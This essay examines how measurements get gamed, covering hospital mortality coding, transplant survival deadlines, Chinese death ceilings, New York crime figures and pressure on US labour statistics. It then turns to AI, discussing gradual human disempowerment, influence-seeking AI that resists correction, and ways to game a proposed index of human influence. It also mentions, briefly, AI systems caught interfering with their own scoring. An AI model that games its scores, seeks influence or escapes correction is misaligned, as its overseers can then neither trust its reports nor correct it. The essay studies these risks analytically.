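A hospital that treats many frail people will have more deaths than one that treats athletes, however good its doctors are. In 1999 Brian Jarman of Imperial College London and his colleagues introduced a measure that tries to allow for this, the hospital standardised mortality ratio:

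100 × observed deaths / expected deaths.

A statistical model uses factors such as each patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses to calculate the expected number of deaths. A ratio of 100 is the national average, and a higher ratio means that more patients died than expected. The company Dr Foster Intelligence published the English ratios in an annual hospital guide.

The model takes its diagnoses from codes, which clerks assign after reading the doctors' notes. One code marks palliative care, which aims to keep a patient comfortable rather than cure them. The model rates patients with this code as very likely to die. This is reasonable, because a hospital that took in dying people would otherwise look dangerous. But it also means that a hospital can improve its ratio by giving the code to more patients, even if no more of them survive.

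In an invented example, 100 patients die at a hospital in a year when the model expects 90 deaths, so its ratio is 111. The clerks then go back through the notes and add the palliative code to 40 patients. The model had given each of them a 10 per cent chance of dying and now gives each a 60 per cent chance. Every recoded patient adds half an expected death, so the 40 of them add 20, and the model now expects 110 deaths. The ratio becomes

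100 × 100 / 110 ≈ 91.

The same 100 people have died, but the hospital has gone from 11 per cent worse than expected to 9 per cent better.

English hospitals did start using the code much more. The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’* reports that the share of hospital deaths with a palliative code rose from 3.3 per cent in 2006–07 to 16.4 per cent in 2012–13. At the trust, or public body, that runs the Lister Hospital, the share rose from about 10 per cent in 2008 to 43.5 per cent, the highest in the country. The trust denied trying to hide anything.

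The best-known case is Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose care the regulator called "appalling" in 2009. That same year, Dr Foster's guide ranked it the ninth safest in England, as the journalist Nigel Hawkes (2010) pointed out in *Patient coding and the ratings game*. Its death ratio for broken hips was 19.87, as if its patients were a fifth as likely to die as those elsewhere. When Hawkes asked about this, the trust credited better coding, according to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*. The trust's coding manager later explained that if a patient came in with a broken hip and then had a long bout of pneumonia, the clerks might now record pneumonia as the main diagnosis. If that patient then died, the death was no longer counted under broken hips.

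It is much less clear that anyone meant to deceive. The trade journal HSJ reported that in 2011 Jarman told a public inquiry about three trusts in the West Midlands, including Mid Staffordshire, where palliative coding had risen sharply during 2008, just as the regulator began to investigate. By autumn 2008 the three were using the code for about 30, 40 and 78 per cent of patients, according to HSJ, though these seem to be shares of deaths. Jarman called the rise a concerted effort. One of the trusts replied that its clerks had misread an instruction, and Mid Staffordshire's coding manager said she had begun to code every death herself, out of respect for the dead. The inquiry found no evidence of a conspiracy.

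This makes the problem worse in one way, because it suggests that people can capture a figure while behaving honestly. A hospital with a bad ratio has good reason to search its records for mistakes that make it look worse, and little reason to search for those that make it look better. Straight Statistics reports that when Basildon and Thurrock learned it had the worst ratio in England, it decided to recruit more coders rather than more doctors.

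Coding can also make a hospital look worse than it is. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, examined nearly 75,000 admissions at the trust that runs the hospitals in Shrewsbury and Telford, whose ratio had jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. When they plotted observed and expected deaths separately, they found that observed deaths had hardly changed but expected deaths had fallen, most clearly at the Telford hospital, where clerks had been recording fewer illnesses per patient.

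The same check would expose the invented hospital at once, since its deaths stay at 100 while its expected deaths jump by 20. Jarman made a similar point in reply to Hawkes, writing that analysts can detect sudden changes in coding and can also count the patients who die in the week after leaving hospital. A slow change would be harder to detect, because it would look much like patients gradually getting sicker.

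The Shrewsbury and Telford trust also reviewed its own case notes and found no significant concerns about its care. In 2022 an independent review led by the midwife Donna Ockenden concluded that 201 babies who died there over about two decades might have survived with better maternity care. So a hospital can find an innocent explanation for one bad figure and still be failing patients badly, though the review doesn't show that the jump in the ratio was real.

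Every way of repairing the ratio had a drawback. NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) explains that England's official indicator makes no allowance for palliative care because trusts record it so differently. Telstra Health, which now produces Jarman's ratio, considered doing the same. In its slides for *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), it reported that the share of hospital stays with the palliative care code ranged from 0.9 per cent at one trust to 5.7 per cent at another, partly because trusts with their own palliative team find it easier to record. It still advised keeping the allowance, because patients with blood poisoning who had the code were four times as likely to die as those without it, so dropping the allowance would penalise hospitals that look after the dying. Two years later the company dropped it, citing possible bias, according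 to a notice from Telstra Health (2024). In an article it paid for, Telstra Health UK reports that its new version, which also made many other changes, moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band.

Recoding probably produced less than half of the recorded improvement in English hospitals. The official ratio fell by 24 per cent over five and a half years. Without the adjustment for patients' other illnesses, which clerks had been recording more fully, it fell by 18 per cent.

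### Alive at one year

When a measure depends on results at a fixed date, people can focus on the results at that date. From 2007, US regulators judged transplant programmes largely by the share of patients still alive one year after their operation. A programme that fell too far below its expected survival rate could lose its funding from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. More than 20 programmes lost this funding in about a decade, and most of them closed.

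In 2019 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published recordings of staff meetings at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. Of the 38 patients who received heart transplants there in 2018, six had died within a year. The survival rate was therefore 84.2 per cent, compared with about 91.5 per cent nationally, and a seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6 per cent. The staff feared that the seventh would be Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran who had suffered brain damage and had not woken up since his transplant in September 2018.

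In April 2019 the programme's director, Mark Zucker, told the team to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next federal report. He also warned them not to offer the family comfort care until September, a year after the operation. Zucker himself called this unethical, but defended it on the grounds that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down".

Other patients besides Young were affected. Staff recalled a lung patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, then went to a rehabilitation centre and died the same day. Another man wanted to go home for a holiday weekend, but his medical record states that he would remain in hospital to reach his one-year anniversary. Transplant centres elsewhere have protected their survival rates before the transplant, by turning away very sick patients or rejecting imperfect organs. This raises survival among people who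 get a transplant but can deny one to someone who would have benefited.

Young was still alive on the anniversary, so he counted as a success. He died in September 2022 without ever waking up, as ProPublica later reported. The survival rate had stopped showing what patients hope for from a new heart, even though nobody had falsified it. Regulators could use a later date, such as five years after the operation, because it would be much harder to keep a patient alive that long by intensive care alone. But they would then wait four years longer to find out about a bad surgical team.

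Federal inspectors found that the hospital had repeatedly failed to follow its own recommendations after operations went wrong, including one to check blood pressure more often. According to ProPublica, they judged that this had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious finding. They also found no evidence that doctors had told Young's family how poor his prognosis was. The hospital disputed several of the findings and said it had kept the family informed. If the inspectors were right, the falling survival rate was a valid warning about the hospital's care, and staff who tried to keep the rate up were weakening that warning.

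The inspectors came because of ProPublica's articles, which relied on staff who had leaked recordings and records. The hospital's compliance hotline had received no complaints about transplant patients, and the inspectors faulted employees for giving patients' information to a journalist.

### Deaths below the ceiling

Chinese officials reported imaginary harvests in 1958 partly to protect their careers. In 2004 China's government gave each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked losing their chance of promotion. If everyone had reported honestly, about as many provinces should have finished the year slightly above a ceiling as slightly below it. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that far fewer provinces reported totals slightly above the ceiling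 than slightly below it, in every category of death.

That pattern is strong evidence that officials manipulated the figures near the ceiling, but it doesn't show how many deaths they left out. The scheme may have saved lives too. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, which could mean safer roads and mines, more manipulation, or both.

The economist Luis Martínez tested whether governments exaggerate economic growth in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared official figures with satellite records of each country's brightness at night. Richer places generally use more light, and a finance ministry can't easily change what a satellite records. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much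 as 35 per cent.

Such an exaggeration compounds. If an economy grows by 4 per cent a year and the government reports 5.4 per cent, after 20 years the official figure for the size of the economy will be about 31 per cent too high.

Martínez found that differences in economic structure, such as any greater reliance by autocracies on mining, which needs less light, did not explain the result. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer institutions to stop them. Manipulation is therefore the most likely explanation, but the method uses averages over many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular government lied about a particular year.

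New York's crime figures are a more mixed case. In 1994 the city's police department introduced CompStat, a system of regular meetings where senior officers questioned local commanders about their areas' crime figures. Some officers responded by recording thefts as lost property or discouraging victims from making a report. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded his superiors pressing officers to do such things. In October 2009 police took him from his home to a psychiatric ward, where he spent six days. An internal investigation later supported much of what he alleged.

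Clarke uses CompStat as an example of a proxy that may have done more harm than good. He reports that in one year the official figures showed crime down by 80 per cent, while officers interviewed put the fall at about 40 per cent. He thinks it plausible that pressure on the police made cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat.

In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the criminologist Franklin Zimring found support for the official figures in records that the police did not keep. The health department's count of homicides and the number of insurance claims for stolen cars had both fallen about as steeply as the police figures. New York really had become much safer, even though some of its officers were cheating. But for a stolen purse or a minor assault, the police report is often the only record.

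### Counting again

An official count can be badly wrong even if nobody has tried to manipulate it. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 for months. It included only deaths that someone had formally attributed to the storm. If an old man with failing lungs died because his oxygen machine had no electricity, his doctor would probably have written "respiratory failure" on the death certificate without mentioning the hurricane.

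The island's governor commissioned researchers at George Washington University to make a better estimate. They ignored the stated causes of death and estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with a likely range of 2,658 to 3,290. The government adopted the estimate as its official toll in August 2018.

About 8 per cent of the population left Puerto Rico after the storm, so fewer deaths than usual would have been expected there. A version of the estimate that ignored the emigration gave fewer than half as many excess deaths.

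A separate team, led from Harvard, visited 3,299 households and asked who had died, instead of using death certificates. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths, but their survey was small for this purpose, and the likely range ran from 793 to 8,498. The two studies' estimates differed a good deal. But even the bottom of the wider range was 12 times the official toll of 64, so either study was enough to show that the official toll was far too low.

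Records kept abroad can serve the same purpose. In *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel checked China's growth statistics against its trading partners' records of exports to China. A Chinese official who altered the national accounts to hide a slump would have no way to alter those records. The three economists found that the official growth figures tracked the economy better after 2008 than before, so a check of this kind can also show that a government deserves more trust.

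Several independent measures are harder to capture than one because a manipulator has to change all of them and make the changes agree. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of capture. If the chances are independent, the probability that somebody has captured all three of a set of measures is

0.3³ = 0.027,

or less than 3 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that one party secretly controls all three. The probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, which is about 12 per cent. Adding seven more measures under the same possible control would bring it down only to about 10 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) After the first few, it matters more who produces a measure than how many measures there are.

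More measures can also give people more excuses. A defender of Mid Staffordshire could have cited its ranking among the safest hospitals in the same year the regulator condemned it. President Trump rejected the new estimate for Puerto Rico in September 2018 and accused Democrats of inflating it. When figures conflict, somebody has to find out which is right, which in the English hospitals meant sending inspectors. In his reply to Hawkes, Jarman noted that inspectors found poor care at both Mid Staffordshire and Basildon after the regulator had rated them well based on information the trusts had supplied.

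### A dismissal in Washington

A government can also pressure the people who do the measuring. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the country's employment figures, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures.

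Large revisions were not a sign of rigging. The bureau publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then corrects it when the late answers arrive. The commissioner doesn't calculate the estimates and normally sees them only after her staff have finished.

The figures that followed were no better. Under an acting commissioner, William Wiatrowski, the bureau reported in September that employers had added 22,000 jobs in August, and it revised its June figure to a loss of 13,000. A few days later it announced that, according to tax records, the country had probably gained 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had estimated. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had proposed suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September,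 and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau. The next month the bureau lowered its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

The staff therefore seem to have kept publishing bad news, at least in the months after the dismissal. Outside data gave them some protection. Employers file tax returns with state governments, so anyone who inflated the monthly survey would eventually have to explain why the jobs were missing from the returns. Payroll companies and private forecasters also publish their own estimates. But the bureau compiles the tax records too, and private companies check their estimates against official data, so neither source is fully independent of the bureau.

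It is harder to tell whether the dismissal has made anyone more cautious, because a statistician who chooses the more flattering of two defensible methods leaves no obvious trace. Figures can also go missing. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the bureau did not conduct its October household survey, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

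### When one system does all the counting

People exposed most of these manipulations by asking questions or by refusing to go along. Hawkes asked a hospital about an implausible number. Employees in Newark handed over recordings, and Schoolcraft made his own. Clarke thinks this is an important difference between human institutions and AI, because outsiders can understand a human institution well enough that people who tamper with its measurements tend to get caught, whereas current machine learning systems are hard to interpret.

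Rohin Shah replied that machine learning systems are much more interpretable than humans, so replacing people with them one at a time shouldn't make tampering harder to catch. Another commenter doubted this, because you can ask a newspaper editor why she put a story on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. Clarke conceded part of Shah's point but still suspected that competition would push institutions made of AI systems into forms quite unlike human ones, which outsiders might find much harder to understand.

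Even if Shah is right about each system, a hospital run by AI might have no uneasy nurse to leak a recording. Its owners could instruct the systems to report misconduct, and the systems might do so more reliably than frightened employees. But this would work only if the owners wanted the reports and the systems were honest, and researchers have already caught AI systems interfering with their own scoring.

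The separate checks might not remain separate either. Suppose one company's AI treats patients, writes their notes and assigns the codes, while the statistics office uses the same AI to estimate excess deaths and analysts use it to interpret satellite images and foreign customs records. An error or a motive in that one system could then affect all these sources of data. Christiano's society could lose all its means of detecting problems at once in this way, despite its additional auditors and cameras. Buying from several companies would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because their models already give such similar answers.

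Some checks need very little technology. Interviewers could visit households and ask who had died, as the Harvard team did. If they covered 10,000 people in a country where 1 per cent of the population dies each year, they should hear of about 100 deaths in a normal year, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 80 or above 120. If the true death rate rose by half, they would hear of about 150, which would be hard to attribute to chance. They would probably miss a rise of a tenth, and would need to cover at least 40,000 people to have a reasonable chance of noticing it within a year.

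A country could easily afford such a survey, and a university or a church could run one without the government's help. It would reveal a disaster that every official figure concealed. It would be less effective at exposing a loss that grew by 1 or 2 per cent a year, unless the interviews continued for decades and people believed the results over the official figures.

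## Which losses would leave every figure looking good, and who could still act?

A household survey could show that more people were dying than the government admitted. But if people were living longer than ever and had lost only their say over what happens next, the survey wouldn't show the loss. Nobody would have to falsify a figure to hide it, because the usual figures for health, wealth and security don't measure it.

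### Twice the income and a twentieth of the decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a loss might look like. As AI takes over people's jobs, workers' share of national income, which has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, falls towards zero. People still live well on dividends or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and eventually most economic activity may serve no human purpose. Crime falls and public services improve. Citizens still vote and politicians still pass laws, but AI systems draft those laws and advise on what they mean.

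For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways produce and share more of their art than ever but have little influence within the states they live in. The comparison is imperfect because people in many of these communities are poorer and die younger than their neighbours, so their loss does show up in figures for income and life expectancy.

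To see a case where it wouldn't, suppose that people and AI systems together spend 100 units a year, and that people decide how to spend 90 of them. Some decades later people's income has doubled, so they spend 180 units, but this is now only 5 per cent of the total. Total spending must then be

180 / 0.05 = 3,600.

The economy has grown 36-fold, and AI systems decide how to spend 3,420 units instead of 10. People are twice as rich, and the government would probably campaign on these figures.

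People would notice the change if AI systems competed with them for scarce resources. The supply of land can't grow 36-fold. If land were divided among buyers in proportion to their spending, people's share would drop from 90 to 5 per cent, an eighteenth of what they had. At the extreme, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. People would object strongly to going hungry, so this could trigger a correction. The loss doesn't show in the figures only as long as people keep enough land, energy and food to live well.

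Lost wages would also be hard to miss, but they might come late. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Even then, household incomes might not fall if dividends or government payments replaced the wages.

### Is it a catastrophe?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson doubted that delegating work to AI could leave people much worse off. Someone who hires an agent, such as a builder or a lawyer, can't watch everything the agent does, so the agent can keep a little extra, which economists call an agency rent. Hanson thought it plausible that AI systems would collect larger rents as they became more capable. But he knew of nothing in the economic literature to suggest that these rents would grow large enough to ruin the people who hired them.

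The AI researcher Tom Davidson and a colleague put this objection to Christiano while writing *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. Christiano replied that people would probably become richer in absolute terms unless conflict broke out, much as Americans gain from a richer China unless the two countries fight. But AI systems could use their rents to gain influence, and people care about "our fraction of influence over the future" as well as their wealth.

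A footnote to the post addresses why the fraction should matter if the total is growing. In the example above, people can do twice as much as before, and it isn't obvious that they suffer because AI systems can do 342 times as much. The footnote suggests that resources are finite, so one party gains influence at another's expense, which is true of land but not of songs or medical knowledge.

One could therefore say that nothing terrible has happened. A nurse, as one of eight billion people, already has almost no influence over the future. She would hardly notice if that fell to an eighteenth, but she would notice if her pay doubled. In his later notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson adds that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to properly aligned AI. The figure of 5 per cent doesn't show whether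 people have lost control or delegated it. A woman who lets a fund manager invest her pension makes almost none of the decisions, but she can still move her money.

The case for calling it a catastrophe rests on what the future could have been worth. Forethought's *Better Futures* illustrates this with a future that has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding near-total loss and then reaches only 10 per cent of its possible value. Raising that 10 per cent to 12.5 would do as much good as removing the risk of near-total loss altogether, since

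0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.

On this view, if the activity that AI systems direct is worthless, people in the example have lost most of what the future could have held, although they are richer than before. But if a future's value is proportional to the share that people direct, the fall from 90 to 5 per cent destroys 85 per cent of the potential value, and the death of everyone afterwards would destroy only another 5 per cent. Most people would probably find the deaths far worse, which suggests that they care about more than unrealised potential.

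Both sides could agree that it matters whether people can get their share back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the main role in determining humanity's future. The people in the example suffer only disenfranchisement, so they might be able to end it if they noticed it and still had some influence over the institutions around them.

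### Why rulers have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues say that people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because governments and firms need their work, taxes and obedience. They think this second influence may matter more. Past societies could do terrible things, but they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they ran on human labour. If AI replaces that labour, nothing guarantees that a society that fails to meet those needs will still collapse.

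The word "collapsed" is a little too strong, because China's government survived a famine that killed between 2 and 7 per cent of the population. But it abandoned its worst policies, and it could hardly have lasted indefinitely without the people who grew the food.

The smaller the share of tax revenue that people generate, the less a government loses when harm makes them less productive. Suppose a harmful policy makes people so ill that they produce 30 per cent less. If they generate 90 per cent of the government's tax revenue, it loses 27 per cent of its income, which would be a national emergency. If they generate 5 per cent, the same illness reduces its income by 1.5 per cent, which a finance minister might blame on an ordinary bad year.

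The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these states need little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Qatar comes fairly close to a society whose figures look good while most people have no say, because its citizens have high incomes and good health care but little political power. Norway also grew rich on oil but remained a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. Even oil states need human officials, soldiers and oil workers, so we can't learn from them what a government would do if it needed nobody.

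Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues make a great point by applying the same reasoning to culture. The guardrail Sahoo mentions against harmful customs works only while communities need productive, and therefore living, members. A movement could keep spreading after its human followers had died if AI produced its sermons and films, and a society whose machines grew its food could keep a custom that left everyone too listless to farm.

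Davidson expects consumers to limit harmful culture. He argues that people have strong survival instincts, would still own most of the wealth, and would copy those who avoided harmful content when they saw them doing better. Someone replying to his notes objected that culture largely determines what consumers want. As an example, the commenter said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. This only partly answers the objection, because a firm that owns such a system may well use it to produce whatever gets the most clicks.

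### Owners, voters and soldiers

Even if no human earns a wage, Davidson expects the income from the machines to go to their human owners, who could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, he thinks governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent.

But owners depend on a state that enforces their rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position. Ownership also gives people less security when it is all they have. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In an economy without wages, everybody is in the pensioner's position.

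These are good reasons to expect most people to lose leverage, but they apply less strongly to the largest owners. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would entrench the already powerful and give society less incentive to care about people in general.

Voters might still be able to act. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI will disempower people by saying that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes may discourage work less in AI systems than in people, because an AI system may have no clear sense of leisure.

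Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would matter as much. A government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their cooperation loses less by curtailing their rights. Ministers who rely on AI to draft and interpret the law may also struggle to do anything the AI doesn't recommend. Redistribution could even make this worse, because people who live on state payments have lost their economic leverage over the state and are easier for it to pressure.

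In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one participant compared the future of formal power with that of the British monarchy. Officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but he no longer has much say in what the duties are. Another participant objected that English kings did not give up their power without a struggle. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II was deposed after trying the same, and later monarchs gave up powers partly to avoid a similar fate. If that is right, the monarchy is a precedent for a violent takeover rather than a gradual loss of power.

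The same participant also described a gentler cause. Kings and aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire, and some sincerely came to believe they should give up power. This was preference shaping, or at least persuasion, and most people now think its results were good.

Armed forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it and individual soldiers can refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues expect autonomous weapons and AI surveillance to weaken both restraints and to let the state break up protests before they grow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over armed forces may shrink in steps too small to notice until people have already given up their authority. This may be the most dangerous loss of leverage, because owners and voters both need somebody to enforce their rights.

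Whoever commanded the machines would still have leverage, probably more than any ruler in history. Davidson therefore thinks extreme concentration of power among a few humans is much more likely than everyone losing power. If developers have solved alignment, he guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and these leaders would be few enough to strike a deal.

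Participants in the discussion gave several reasons these leaders might fail. Leaders already ignore good advice. An AI system that works for a ministry may serve the ministry's interests over the minister's. A ruler might accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI takes over afterwards. Even if the leaders succeeded, everyone else would depend on people who were benefiting from the existing arrangement.

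### Does lock-in need influence-seeking AI?

If some people keep power and AI systems don't resist them, those people should be able to reverse a bad state of affairs. One commenter on an AI safety forum used this reasoning to argue that the first part of Christiano's story can become an existential catastrophe only if it includes influence-seeking AI. The commenter went through Clarke's five mechanisms:

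| Clarke's mechanism | The commenter's answer |
|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action problems | These exist now, and there is no reason to expect them to be much worse in several hundred years |
| Regulatory capture | The underlying worry is that the companies have bad values, which aligning AI with their intentions would not fix |
| Ambiguity about whether anything is wrong | As with short-term incentives, there is no reason to expect it to get much worse |
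| Dependency | This explains why people could not give up AI, but not why they could not repair it |
| Opposition from AI systems | This is influence-seeking by definition |

On dependency, the commenter pointed out that a country would struggle to ban YouTube but doesn't need to. YouTube's recommendation algorithm originally maximised clicks, but the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Another participant agreed that influence-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent, and put the remaining harm in the same category as the failures of the education system.

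The answer on regulatory capture is about what alignment researchers should work on. It is no comfort to the people who would live under such companies, because their situation could be just as permanent under a board of directors as under an AI system. The answer on dependency is better, but it holds only if people can still recognise what needs repair.

Preference shaping can undermine that assumption. YouTube could improve its algorithm because viewers could report that they disliked what they had clicked on. If the company had instead asked Bob, Carroll and colleagues' imaginary user, after its algorithm had made him a conspiracy theorist, he would have given every conspiracy video top marks. The algorithm would not have resisted anyone or tried to gain power, and the engineers would have had full power to change it, but they would have seen no sign that they should.

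But this only partly escapes the argument, because Bob goes back to his natural state as soon as the system stops. If AI systems do nothing to protect themselves, an outage, an outsider or a new owner with different ideas could still set off a correction. As long as the yearly chance of that doesn't shrink towards zero, preference shaping alone causes a long delay rather than lock-in.

The delay becomes permanent if people do something during it that they can't undo. One of Kulveit's co-authors told Davidson that people might knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand power to it, even if they could build AI without that tendency. Davidson imagined a different handover, in which people give nearly all their influence to AI systems that don't seek power but don't serve human interests either. In his story, people come to believe AI systems deserve to inherit the future. They prefer assistants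 that play down what humanity is losing and treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. Nobody expects to die, so even the powerful have little selfish reason to stop.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer by then. A reply noted that old people usually lose their influence well before they die. He was also unsure why people could never take back control from AI systems that weren't seeking power, which is close to the commenter's point. Even if lock-in requires influence-seeking AI, preference shaping could still lead to lock-in, because people might come to want that kind of AI and then build it.

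### Measuring human influence

If the usual figures don't show this loss, researchers could try to measure it directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it.

Employment figures would not be enough to show whether people were losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If teams of people and AI assistants win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less, human influence could shrink while everybody still had a job.

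Sahoo proposes the most detailed measure, an index of human influence over culture. It is a weighted average of four scores, each between 0 and 1. The last column of the table, which is not his, gives one way to raise each score without any improvement.

| Score | What it measures | How to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The share of people's attention that goes to work made mainly by humans | Credit a human with work that AI mostly did |
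| Selection | The share of choices about what to show people that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach | Have staff override a few trivial choices |
| Participation | Time people spend socialising with other humans, divided by the time they spend with humans and AI together | Let friends send each other messages that AI wrote |
| Diversity | The variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human culture, up to a maximum of 1 | Let human culture become less varied |

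Companies whose AI systems reach many people would have to report their contributions to these scores every quarter. If any score fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months, regulators would have to hold a review, and the companies would bear the burden of proof. Citizens' assemblies drawn by lot would choose the weights and the size of fall that forces a review.

A slow decline could avoid that review. If the limit is 5 points, participation could fall by 4 points a year, from 0.90 to 0.30 in fifteen years, without triggering the rule. Sahoo also provides for warning levels that make the assemblies re-examine their standards. These could catch a slow decline if nobody kept lowering them.

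The selection score looks especially easy to capture. Sahoo counts oversight as meaningful if a human has authority to override the algorithm and records show that this happens often enough. Suppose a video site has 80 per cent of the total reach and humans oversee 10 per cent of its choices, while at the other channels they oversee 60 per cent. The score is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

The site then hires staff to replace a few recommendations each hour and claims that humans now oversee everything. If regulators accept the claim, the score rises to 0.92, though viewers see almost the same videos. This can happen without anyone lying, just as hospital clerks could improve a death ratio while sincerely correcting their records.

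The diversity score can rise because human culture has become less varied. Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is higher when works are spread more evenly over more categories. If human culture is spread evenly over 16 styles and AI-made culture over 8, their entropies are 4 and 3 bits, so the score is 3/4. If people then abandon half their styles, the entropy of human culture also falls to 3 bits and the score becomes a perfect 1. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline may shrink and says the assemblies would have to recalibrate the standard.

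Much therefore depends on the assemblies, but their members' preferences may have changed along with everyone else's. People who grew up with AI companions might see no reason to give participation much weight, or to order a review when it falls. Sahoo tries to avoid this by having assemblies set rules before companies release a new type of product. This approach should work better for the first generation than for the third. He admits that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that a community might legitimately choose something the index counts as disempowerment.

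Participation would probably be the hardest of the four scores to manipulate, because independent researchers could ask a random sample of people whom they had talked to the day before. If researchers asked the same questions for fifty years, the record would be useful even if nobody minded the trend at the time, because anyone who later became concerned could see how much had changed.

None of the four scores shows whether people could take back control, and so whether the loss would be temporary. A more direct test would be a yearly drill in which a court or tax office worked without its AI systems for a week while outsiders recorded what its staff could no longer do. The public would have to put up with slow service that week, and people who saw nothing wrong with depending on AI might not think the drill worth the trouble.
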